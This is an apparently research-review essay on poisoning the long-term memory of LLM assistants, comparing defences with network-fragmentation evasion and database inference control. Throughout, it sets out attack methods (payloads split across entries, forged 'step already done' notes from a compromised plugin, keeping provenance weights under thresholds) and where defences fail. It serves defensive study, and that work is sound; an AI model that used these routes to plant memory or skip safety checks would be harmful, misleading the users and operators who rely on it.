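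The difficulty is choosing which entries to screen together. If an assistant retrieves three entries at a time and already has 499, a new entry can appear in 124,251 different groups. Searching for similar entries narrows the choice, but two entries with little in common can still match the same future request. The model judge in *MemPoison* received only a summary of the memory and removed just over half of the corruption from split entries. *MemPoison* did not test a judge given the full text of the entries likely to be retrieved with the new one.

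A check at retrieval can take the request into account and has to cover only one group of entries, the retrieved set. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes an auditor of this kind, in which a model (GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5) receives the whole set and returns a cleaned version for the assistant to use. But this adds a model call to every request that uses memory, whereas a check made when an entry is written runs once per entry.

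In *MemPoison*, Gao and colleagues removed all the parts of a split payload from the retrieved set, and 88.9% of the corrupted answers became correct. This suggests how much a perfect check at retrieval could achieve, but a real auditor would miss some parts and remove some harmless entries.

Some screens at retrieval still judge entries one at a time. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built a defence called AM-Sentry for assistants that handle email and calendars. Its retrieval screen goes through the entries in turn and drops any that meet one of four conditions:

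- The entry is not relevant to the request.
- It contains directives, unless they come from a trusted source.
- It comes from an untrusted outside source and makes claims that the screen cannot verify.
- It contradicts trusted information.

Only the last condition compares an entry with anything else in memory. The three deployment statements are relevant, contain no directives and do not contradict one another, so the screen would probably drop them only if their source were untrusted. The screen has the same weakness as a monitor that searches packets one at a time.

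AM-Sentry did well against single entries. Torres and colleagues tested 16 attack scenarios, each with one harmful message, on five memory systems and four models. Without a defence, the systems stored the harmful content about 98% of the time, and it changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time. With the retrieval screen and AM-Sentry's strictest rules for storing entries, the average attack success rate was below 12% for three of the models and 20% for the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B.

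The defence reduced usefulness only slightly. With one of the memory systems, the score for how closely answers matched a reference (from 0 to 1) fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on three models and hardly changed on the fourth. But the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues left attacks with several payloads at once to future work.

### Comparing entries with one another

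*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against memory entries that look harmless when screened one at a time. For each retrieved entry, A-MemGuard works out the reasoning it would produce for the current request. It then drops entries whose reasoning departs from the consensus and stores a lesson about each failure in a second memory.

This approach evaluates each entry in the context of the request, which should help against dormant entries. It is less suited to attacks split across several entries, because each line of reasoning starts from a single entry. Neither the statement that a company has two environments nor the statement that one of them is faster leads to anything harmful. The entry with the attacker's address might stand out, but if it does not, A-MemGuard never checks the entries in combination.

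A consensus can also be wrong. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against a few harmful entries but fails when an attacker stores many that agree. If the assistant retrieves three entries, two matching false ones are a majority.

With only one entry, there is no consensus to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the check in this case. It also skips the check if the program cannot parse the model's output after trying to repair it, so in both cases the defence in effect fails open.

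Torres and colleagues add that the method does not suit memories that store facts, because a fact such as a phone number has no line of reasoning to compare. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops over 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. However, the survey describes a different design, in which the system updates the memory only after several sources agree, so these figures need checking against the original tests.

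### Tracking where entries came from

A memory system could group entries by source, just as a monitor groups packets by connection. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das argue that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, and their defence examines the metadata of the whole retrieved batch. For example, three entries that one account supplied within an hour might deserve a closer look if they all match the same request, though they might also be notes from an ordinary meeting.

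Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, go further and track what each entry came from. This matters because an assistant may read an untrusted document, summarise it and store the summary as its own work. Their system, MemLineage, works as follows:

1. Each entry carries its writer's digital signature and a trust label from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). It also lists its parents, which are the entries or documents in front of the model when it wrote the new entry.
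2. The system gives each parent a weight from 0 to 1 for its influence on the new entry.
3. The new entry takes the highest, and so least trusted, label among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold.
4. When the assistant retrieves an entry, the system verifies the signature and adds the label to the text.
5. Before a sensitive action, such as sending money, a gate checks whether an important detail came from an entry with label 2 or 3. The gate can refuse the action, ask the user, or replace the detail with one from a trusted record.

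The gate does not have to recognise an attack, so splitting a payload should help an attacker little. If three notes from a vendor's website together supply a payment address, all three have label 3, and a payment to that address fails the check. This is an inference from the design, because Ouyang and Hou tested untrusted text that passed through summaries but did not test payloads split across several entries.

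The result depends on how the system sets the weights. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1, but this marks too much as untrusted. A summary of ten trusted notes would get label 3 if a single web page was also in the model's context, even if the page contributed nothing to the summary.

Alternatively, a second model can estimate how much each parent entry influenced a new one. An attacker could then hide an entry's origin by splitting the content across several notes. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a new entry draws equally on five untrusted notes. If the model gives each note a weight of 0.2, none exceeds the threshold, so MemLineage labels the new entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker who keeps every weight low can defeat the rule. Developers can label such entries as untrusted instead, but this causes more false alarms.

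Repeated summarising has a similar effect. In one of their tests, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each summary. By the fifth it was 0.9 × 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.22, so a system with a threshold of 0.3 would have dropped the untrusted label.

In a fully scripted test with three kinds of attack, all three succeeded without a defence, two against signatures alone, and none against MemLineage. This shows that the rules work as designed, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would attempt the harmful action. In a test with GPT-5.3-Codex, an untrusted document led to the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

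Ouyang and Hou also tried the gate on six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents. These tasks did not use long-term memory. The gate blocked all the attacks. The agent completed four of the six original tasks when the gate only refused untrusted details, and five when the gate could replace them with details from a trusted bill. This replacement works only if the system has such a record.

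### When a trusted writer is compromised

A signature identifies who wrote an entry but cannot show that the entry is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studies an attacker who has taken over a plugin with permission to write to memory. The attacker stores notes implying that a required safety step, such as confirming a purchase with the user, has already happened, so the assistant skips it.

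The table gives the results for notes that used ordinary wording and avoided known warning signs. Legitimate skips are cases where the assistant was right not to repeat the step because it really had happened.

| Defence | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips preserved, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 99% | 43% | 67% |
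| Detector for unusual entries | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signatures | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| Always performing the step | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Record of completed steps | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Signatures made almost no difference because the compromised plugin's signature was valid. The wording filter lost a third of the legitimate skips because genuine records of completed checks can sound like forged ones. The detector for unusual entries had a related problem, since some forged notes looked more ordinary than genuine ones.

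The last row is Rahman and Kim's own defence. Trusted program code adds an event to a separate record whenever a safety step runs, and the assistant may skip the step only if the record contains a matching event for the same subject. The attacker can write to memory but not to this record. A chain of keyed hashes lets the system detect forged events. With 1,000 events, the check takes about 1.5 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time one model call takes.

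The record plays much the same role as Apache's reports to Zeek, since both show the defence what actually happened. It should also work against split notes, because the check does not depend on how many entries led the assistant to skip the step. Rahman and Kim did not test this, and their defence protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to it. For example, it would not stop the assistant from giving out a false deployment address unless the developer guarded that decision too. A completed check also stays valid indefinitely unless the developer sets an expiry date.

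### Storing typed fields

The counterpart of a network normalizer would be a memory that stores typed fields instead of free text. For a deployment environment, the fields might be its name, address, speed, source and the date of the last update. A program would extract these values from the conversation, check their format and discard everything else. It would discard an instruction to copy every report to an outside address if no field could hold it.

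The closest evidence comes from *MemPoison*, where the store that broke text into separate facts had a lower corruption rate than the store that kept texts whole. However, the comparison combined single, split and dormant entries, and it did not test a fixed set of fields.

Typed fields cannot remove a false value that has the right format. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested plain false statements on Aegis, an open-source memory system that checks new entries in four stages. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer, for example that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the correct number was 20. Aegis refused none of the 360 exchanges. They made up about 1.2% of the memory, but accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

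The checks were reasonably good at finding hidden instructions, which was their intended task. In their best configuration, they caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a standard test and flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. The paper's abstract reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% alongside the 83%, but that rate comes from a version without a model, which caught 62%. A false number contains no instruction to catch, and a typed store would accept either 15 or 20. Each exchange stated the whole false answer, so these were not split payloads, but the parts of a split payload can look just as ordinary.

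Labelling entries by type can even weaken a check. AM-Sentry's middle set of storage rules calculates

risk = type × (1 − origin)

and rejects an entry if the result is 0.6 or more. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for the user's own statements and 0 for an unknown source. A fact therefore always has a risk of 0, whatever its source, and contact information can never exceed 0.1. If the judge labels the deployment statements as facts and contact details, all three pass this part of the check. The rules also require a minimum score for usefulness, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, they still admitted 70 to 84% of the harmful entries.

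Typed storage loses information too. Suppose a user says, "Use the new server unless the client is in Germany, at least until Maria has checked the contract." A field for the server's address would lose the exception, the time limit and the reason. A developer could add fields for these, but a field that accepts any text would bring back the original problem.

A typed store makes contradictions easier to find, since two values for the number of playlists would belong in the same field. The system would still need a rule for choosing between them. If it kept the first value, as a normalizer does, it would reject every genuine change of address or deadline.

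### Screening with the assistant's own retriever and model

In target-based reassembly, the monitor copies the policy of the host it protects. The counterpart for memory would be to test each new entry on requests that the user often makes. For each request, the system would retrieve entries with the assistant's own search method, both with and without the new entry. It would then run the assistant's own model on both sets with its tools disconnected. If the new entry changed a sensitive detail, such as where a message goes, the system would hold the entry for review.

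In some of the *MemPoison* tests, changing only the retriever's search method changed the corruption rate several-fold. The choice of model also matters. Rahman and Kim found that the reworded notes misled GPT-4o far more often than the smaller Llama model, which they attribute to GPT-4o's better understanding of hints. A small screening model might therefore miss an effect that the notes have on the assistant. It might also judge entries poorly. Under AM-Sentry's strictest storage rules, Llama admitted 77% of harmful entries, while the other three models averaged 15%.

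The removal experiments in *MemPoison* resemble rehearsal, except that they remove entries instead of adding them. Gao and colleagues also knew which answer the attacker wanted. A defender would see only that a new entry changed the answer, and a genuine new address would change it too. Rehearsal can therefore find influential entries, but deciding whether their influence is legitimate requires checking with the user or a trusted record.

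It can also take a lot of computation. To find combinations, the system could remove each entry and each pair of entries from a retrieved set, running the model again each time. This would take six extra runs for a set of three and 120 for a set of 15, the number Karunanidhi used.

Using the assistant's own model to screen entries takes fewer resources but is less reliable. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* used the same model to run the assistant and to help score each new entry for trust. GPT-4o-mini's scores led the system to reject all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each accepted one a perfect score of 1.0, although 54 of the 82 contained malicious instructions.

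A second filter, at retrieval, would have removed none of the 82 because it relied on the same scores. The 82 were single entries with explicit instructions, which should be easier to detect than the parts of a split payload. Screening with the same model the assistant uses therefore helps predict what the assistant will do, but gives little assurance that the model will classify the result as harmful.

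### Quotas, expiry and quarantine

A monitor limits how much unfinished traffic one sender can make it store. A memory system could limit how many entries from untrusted sources it stores or retrieves. Karunanidhi proposed a limit on retrieval after finding serious problems with ranking entries by source.

Aegis ranks entries by a weighted sum that includes their similarity to the request and their trust score, which is 0.7 for ordinary conversation and 0 for untrusted content. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry ranks higher only when its advantage in similarity exceeds

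(trust weight × 0.7) / similarity weight

With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the required advantage is 0.175. The false entries reused the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the ranking had almost no effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the required advantage to 0.544. The table gives the accuracy with these stronger weights for three memories.

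| Untrusted content in memory | Accuracy without source ranking | Accuracy with strong source ranking |
|---|---|---|
| False entries only | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False entries and many harmless ones | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The entries with the correct answers, and no false ones | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The stronger weights pushed almost all untrusted content out of the results in the last two tests. This worked well when the harmless untrusted entries were irrelevant to the questions, but when the answers came from an untrusted source, the assistant could no longer find them.

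Source weighting did well against split entries in *MemPoison*, but in that test the trust weights separated the harmless background entries from the attacker's almost perfectly. Source weighting may do worse in a real memory, where useful facts also come from tools and websites.

Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of the retrieved set that untrusted entries can occupy, without lowering their scores, but has not tested this. The false entries took up three of the 15 places in the retrieved set, so the limit would have had to be below 20% to exclude any of them.

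Limiting each request to one untrusted entry should stop any payload that needs two untrusted parts. It would also stop the assistant from combining facts from two websites, and the one allowed entry could still contain a false statement. The limit depends on accurate source labels, so a compromised trusted writer could bypass it.

Expiry would force an attacker to get all the parts into memory within a certain period. But a patient attacker could store expired parts again, as with a monitor's timeout, and the user would lose old facts that are still true, such as an allergy. Removing entries selectively may lose fewer of these facts. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that stores a verifier's judgements and links between conflicting entries, and uses them to retire entries that are outdated or contradictory. In tests of how well agents completed tasks, which did not measure resistance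 to attacks, the system outperformed the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points.

Quarantine stores a doubtful entry but keeps the assistant from using it until someone approves it. Agent Memory Guard is an open-source tool from the security organisation OWASP. It can quarantine entries and restore an earlier copy of the memory, according to *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*, a comparison by Vectorize, the company behind Hindsight. Restoring a copy would help after an attack, but would also remove any genuine entries stored since that copy was made.

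A stricter check leaves more entries for the user to review. *MemPoison* set its thresholds to keep 85% of harmless entries, so an assistant that stores 20 harmless entries a day would send about three to quarantine. Aegis refused 109 of 124,462 ordinary exchanges, or about 0.09%, but let every false statement through. If the user does not review the queue, the system eventually has to release the waiting entries unchecked or discard them, including the genuine updates.

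## Where does the comparison with networks fail?

When no packets conflict, anyone who follows the standards will rebuild the same message from the same packets. The headers show which packets belong together, where each one goes and when the message is complete, so a monitor can reassemble the message just as the end host does. Memory entries carry no such information, and language has no standard reassembly procedure for a screener to copy. Two readers can draw different conclusions from the same entries.

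### Finding the entries that belong together

A monitor that follows a million connections can use each new packet's header to put the packet in the right group without comparing it with the rest of the traffic.

No label links the statement that a new deployment environment responds faster to the entry with the environment's address. A memory system could group entries by conversation, but an attacker can spread a payload over several conversations. To rule out every harmful combination, a screener would have to check every possible set of entries.

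A memory of 1,000 entries contains 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 possible sets of three. The table gives the numbers for other sizes.

| Entries in each set | Possible sets | Sets that include one particular entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 999 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 498,501 |
| 5 | about 8.25 trillion | about 41 billion |
| 10 | about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

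If a model needed one second to judge a set, it would take more than five years to check every set of three and about 261,000 years to check every set of five. Checking only the sets of three that include a new entry would still take almost six days per entry.

Retrieval makes the problem much smaller, because the assistant reads only one set per request. A user who makes 20 requests a day causes at most 7,300 retrievals a year. Even if every retrieval returned a different set of three, the assistant would read about one in 23,000 of the possible sets.

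But the operator of the memory can't be sure in advance which sets these will be. Yang and colleagues write the text that the assistant retrieves as

c<sub>t</sub> = ρ(M<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

where ρ is the retrieval method, M<sub>t−1</sub> is the memory after the previous session and x<sub>t</sub> is the new request. The operator knows the method, but the user has not yet written the request. The memory also keeps changing, and a new entry can push an older one out of the top three. The operator can test likely requests, but the payload may take effect on a request that nobody thought to test.

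The retrieval method itself might make some sets impossible. Dense retrieval represents each text as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and returns the entries whose embeddings are most similar to the request's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that if the lists are too short, no request can retrieve certain sets. To be able to return every set of *k* entries from *n*, with a clear gap in similarity between the chosen entries and the rest, an embedding needs at least

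ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

numbers, where 2γ is the size of the gap. With their typical value of 0.1 for γ, a memory of 1,000 entries needs at least 8 numbers for sets of three and 23 for sets of ten. Current embeddings are far longer, with up to about 4,096 numbers, so the bound does not exclude any sets in a memory this small. Real retrievers do worse than the bound suggests and probably can't return every set, but the theorem does not identify the sets they miss.

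### No numbering and no last piece

If a fragment is missing, the monitor can see the gap and wait for the piece to arrive.

When a memory holds two of the three deployment statements, nothing in it shows that one is missing. The third might arrive the next day, a year later or never. A monitor is finished with a packet once it has reassembled and searched it, but a memory entry that passed every check can become part of a harmful set whenever the assistant stores something new.

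Entries also have no original order to restore. A retriever usually lists them by relevance, and their order can affect the model's answer. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave 18 models the same material in six orders and counted the questions for which a model's answer changed at least once. When they reordered short passages of text, the answer changed for 13% of questions with Gemini-Pro 3.1, 23% with ChatGPT 5.5 and 24% with Claude Opus 4.7. With the smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, it changed for 72%.

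Some answers would have changed even without reordering, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The researchers checked this by running two Gemini models repeatedly without changing the order, and still attributed a substantial part of the changes to reordering. They used ordinary test questions, so the results don't show how often order determines whether an attack succeeds. But a screener that reads the right three entries in a different order from the assistant may reach a different conclusion.

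### Paraphrases and missing steps

An end host needs every byte of a packet, and a request for the program `phf` must contain those three letters once the server has decoded it. Methods that search for parts of a signature depend on this exactness because they work only if at least one part arrives unchanged.

Someone who writes to an assistant's memory can make a similar point in different words. "The new environment responds faster" and "Pages have loaded in half the time since the move" share few words, but both can support the same conclusion. A list of suspicious phrases would have to cover every such wording.

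A model can also supply a step that nobody wrote down. None of the three deployment statements in *MemPoison* contains an instruction to recommend the attacker's address, and the harmful recommendation first appears in the model's answer. A network monitor can find the attack in the text once it has joined the packets correctly, but a screener that has collected the right memory entries still has to work out what they imply.

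Harmful memory entries may still affect the model when some of them are missing. A packet with a missing fragment never reaches a program, but in *MemPoison*'s experiments, removing one entry from a harmful pair left about a third of the pair's effect on average.

The attacker can't be sure that the original wording will survive, too. Yang and colleagues note that a memory system may extract facts from a conversation, link them or merge them when it writes to the store. If the system merges two parts of a payload into one entry, even a check that reads single entries might catch the payload.

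### A reader whose answers vary

Operating systems join overlapping packets in different ways, but the same computer nearly always treats the same packets the same way. A monitor can therefore keep each computer's policy in a table. A model's answer depends on the whole prompt and the model's version, and it can vary between runs even when both stay the same.

One cause is sampling. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model should always pick the most probable token, but in practice its answers can still vary.

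Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0 on a computer, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the response. Whether an assistant acts on a harmful set of entries could therefore depend on how busy the server is.

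The variation can be large enough to change a verdict. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), models assessed the same documents five times with each of 70 prompts. One of the deployed models changed its verdict on 11 prompts and cited a different passage on 23.

Average results can still be stable. *MemCode* (2026) describes six runs of a memory system on a set of 1,540 questions at a temperature of 0. The number of correct answers varied by only 13, or 0.84 percentage points. But two runs with the same total may get different questions right. A benchmark can therefore measure an attack's average success rate reliably even when nobody can predict the answer to a particular request.

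This makes it harder to test entries in advance. Suppose a set of entries misleads the assistant in 5% of runs. If the operator tries the set 20 times, the chance of seeing no harmful answer is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. The operator would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By contrast, a mapper that probes a consistent host needs only one test for each kind of overlap.

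Whoever runs the model can remove the variation caused by server load. Thinking Machines Lab's method makes the server add numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that its version of this method slowed the model by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for the original. With either version, the model gives the same answer to the same prompt, but a small change to the prompt can still change the answer.

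### Harm that depends on outside facts

The monitors in Ptacek and Newsham's test had a signature for the `phf` attack before it arrived. No such signature exists for the three deployment statements. The same wording can be harmful if the address belongs to an attacker or useful if it belongs to the company. An instruction to send a copy of every financial report to an outside address could come from an attacker or from a manager who has hired an accountant. Even a screener that correctly predicted the assistant's answer would need the company's list of servers, or someone who knows the facts, to tell whether the answer was wrong.

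Network signatures also depend on outside facts, but less so. A request for `phf` can't harm a server that doesn't have the program, so an alarm about it may be unimportant. But a monitor's developers can still specify in advance which request should raise an alarm.

### Where networks are no easier

Conflicting packets also have no single correct reading, as the example of the two shop notices showed. But a monitor that knows a few facts, such as the host's reassembly policy and the number of routers on the way, can usually reduce the possible messages to one. Without those facts, it can still list the possibilities, like the 16 strings that included `nice` and `root`, whereas nobody can list everything a model might conclude from three sentences.

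In other respects, the operator of an assistant's memory has an easier task than the operator of a network monitor.

| | Passive network monitor | Operator of an assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | Has to predict what a separate computer will do | Chooses the store, the retriever and the model |
| The text that the reader received | Reconstructs it from copies of packets | Can record it exactly |
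| Time for checking | Receives only a copy while the packet travels on | Can delay storing an entry |
| Correcting a mistake | Cannot take back data that the host has received | Can delete an entry later |

An operator who chooses the components can use the same retriever and model for screening and for answering requests. The operator has less control if another company runs the model, because that company may update it and decides how its servers group requests.

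An exact log lets the operator investigate an incident by rerunning a request with certain entries removed, as in *MemPoison*'s removal experiments. A passive monitor has no comparable record unless the end host sends reports, as the Apache servers in Munich did.

A log of the text that the model read may not show why an answer was wrong. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) examines memories that store links between facts and use them for retrieval. In one test, text from an attacker turned 8 of 140 correct answers wrong. In six of those eight cases, the model read none of the attacker's passages. They had only changed which other passages the retriever chose. The operator therefore also needs to log how the retriever chose passages.

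A check before storage can take longer than a check on network traffic. In the systems that Yang and colleagues describe, the assistant writes to memory after a session ends, so a slow check does not hold up the conversation. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) uses this extra time for a check that can reject, quarantine, rewrite or allow an entry. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes designs that first save the source unchanged and derive a usable fact from it only after validation. A delay gives other parts of a payload time to arrive, but an attacker can wait until the check is over to send the last part.

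### When deletion does not work

Deleting an entry is a useful safeguard only if the assistant stops using it. Many memory systems keep an outdated fact but mark it as invalid, so that people can look up what the system relied on earlier. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five such systems enforced the mark. They gave each system an old policy, such as one letting a single reviewer approve a software release, and its replacement. They then asked an ordinary question and gave the search results to nine models, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

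None of the five systems enforced the change in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy was invalid. Others recorded it but did not report it to the application, or made the record visible but still returned the old policy. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. The models then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

In these tests, the outdated policies were the organisation's own. An operator who marks an attacker's entry as invalid could have the same problem, since the retriever might still return it. Deleting the entry would avoid this but would destroy evidence that an investigator might need. Shen and colleagues built a guard that leaves the record in the store but withholds it at retrieval, as long as the system shows that the record is invalid or the retrieved facts visibly conflict.

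Removing an entry also leaves behind any summaries the assistant wrote from it. Ouyang and Hou attach a list of parents to each entry, which would help the operator find these summaries. But deletion can't reverse a payment the assistant has already made.

### A closer precedent in databases

Researchers in database security have studied a problem that resembles split memory entries more closely than packet fragmentation does. A multilevel database labels its records by sensitivity and shows users only what their clearance allows. *NCSC Technical Report*, a US National Computer Security Center survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, describes how permitted records can still reveal a secret when someone combines them.

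They distinguish aggregation from inference. In aggregation, a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified. In inference, a user deduces a secret from permitted records. *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Ozsoyoglu, 1991) gives the example of a user who is allowed to see only some of the records about warships and their weapons. If the user knows that every warship carries the same weapons, the permitted records reveal some of the forbidden ones.

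Like memory entries, the records contain nothing that marks them as belonging together, and the conclusion need not appear in any of them. Ashby and colleagues report that no general solution is possible, because a database cannot account for people's outside knowledge and all the ways they reason. A language model similarly applies outside knowledge and reasoning to memory entries.

Even a limited version of the problem is hard. Suppose everyone of the same rank earns the same salary. A user who can see all the ranks and one person's salary can work out the salaries of others with that rank. The database's owner can prevent this by classifying ranks as highly as salaries, but this hides ranks from people who need them. According to Ashby and colleagues, Su proved that choosing the labels to block every inference of this kind while hiding as little as possible is NP-complete, which means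 no known method solves every large case quickly. This version also assumes that the owner can write down all the rules that connect the data, which an assistant's operator can't do for the rules a model might use to connect entries.

Recording where each piece of data came from does not solve the problem either. *Secure Databases* (1979) points out that even access controls that remember the source of information don't interpret its content or track what users have already learned. Later systems kept a history of each user's queries, but according to Ashby and colleagues, these histories can be cumbersome, reveal only some kinds of inference, and do not stop several users from each collecting part of a secret.

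The database comparison also has limits. Someone attacking a database reads records that are usually true, whereas someone attacking an assistant's memory writes entries that may be false, and the victim is the assistant that reads them. The assistant's operator can therefore give the entries to the assistant's own model and see what it concludes. A database owner can't run the same test because the spy is unknown.

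The partial solutions for databases require the owner to specify what needs protection. If the secret is the connection between two kinds of data, such as which client pays for which project, the owner can store the connection in a separate table with a higher classification. For secrets that depend on how much a user has seen, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, argue that owners should name each secret and control how much of it the database discloses. Their method counts the individual records a user has seen, so asking for the same record again does not raise the count.

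An assistant's operator would name the decisions to protect instead of secrets, as Ouyang and Hou's gate and Rahman and Kim's record of completed steps already require. Any decision the operator forgot to name stays unprotected, just as a database can't protect a secret its owner hasn't identified.
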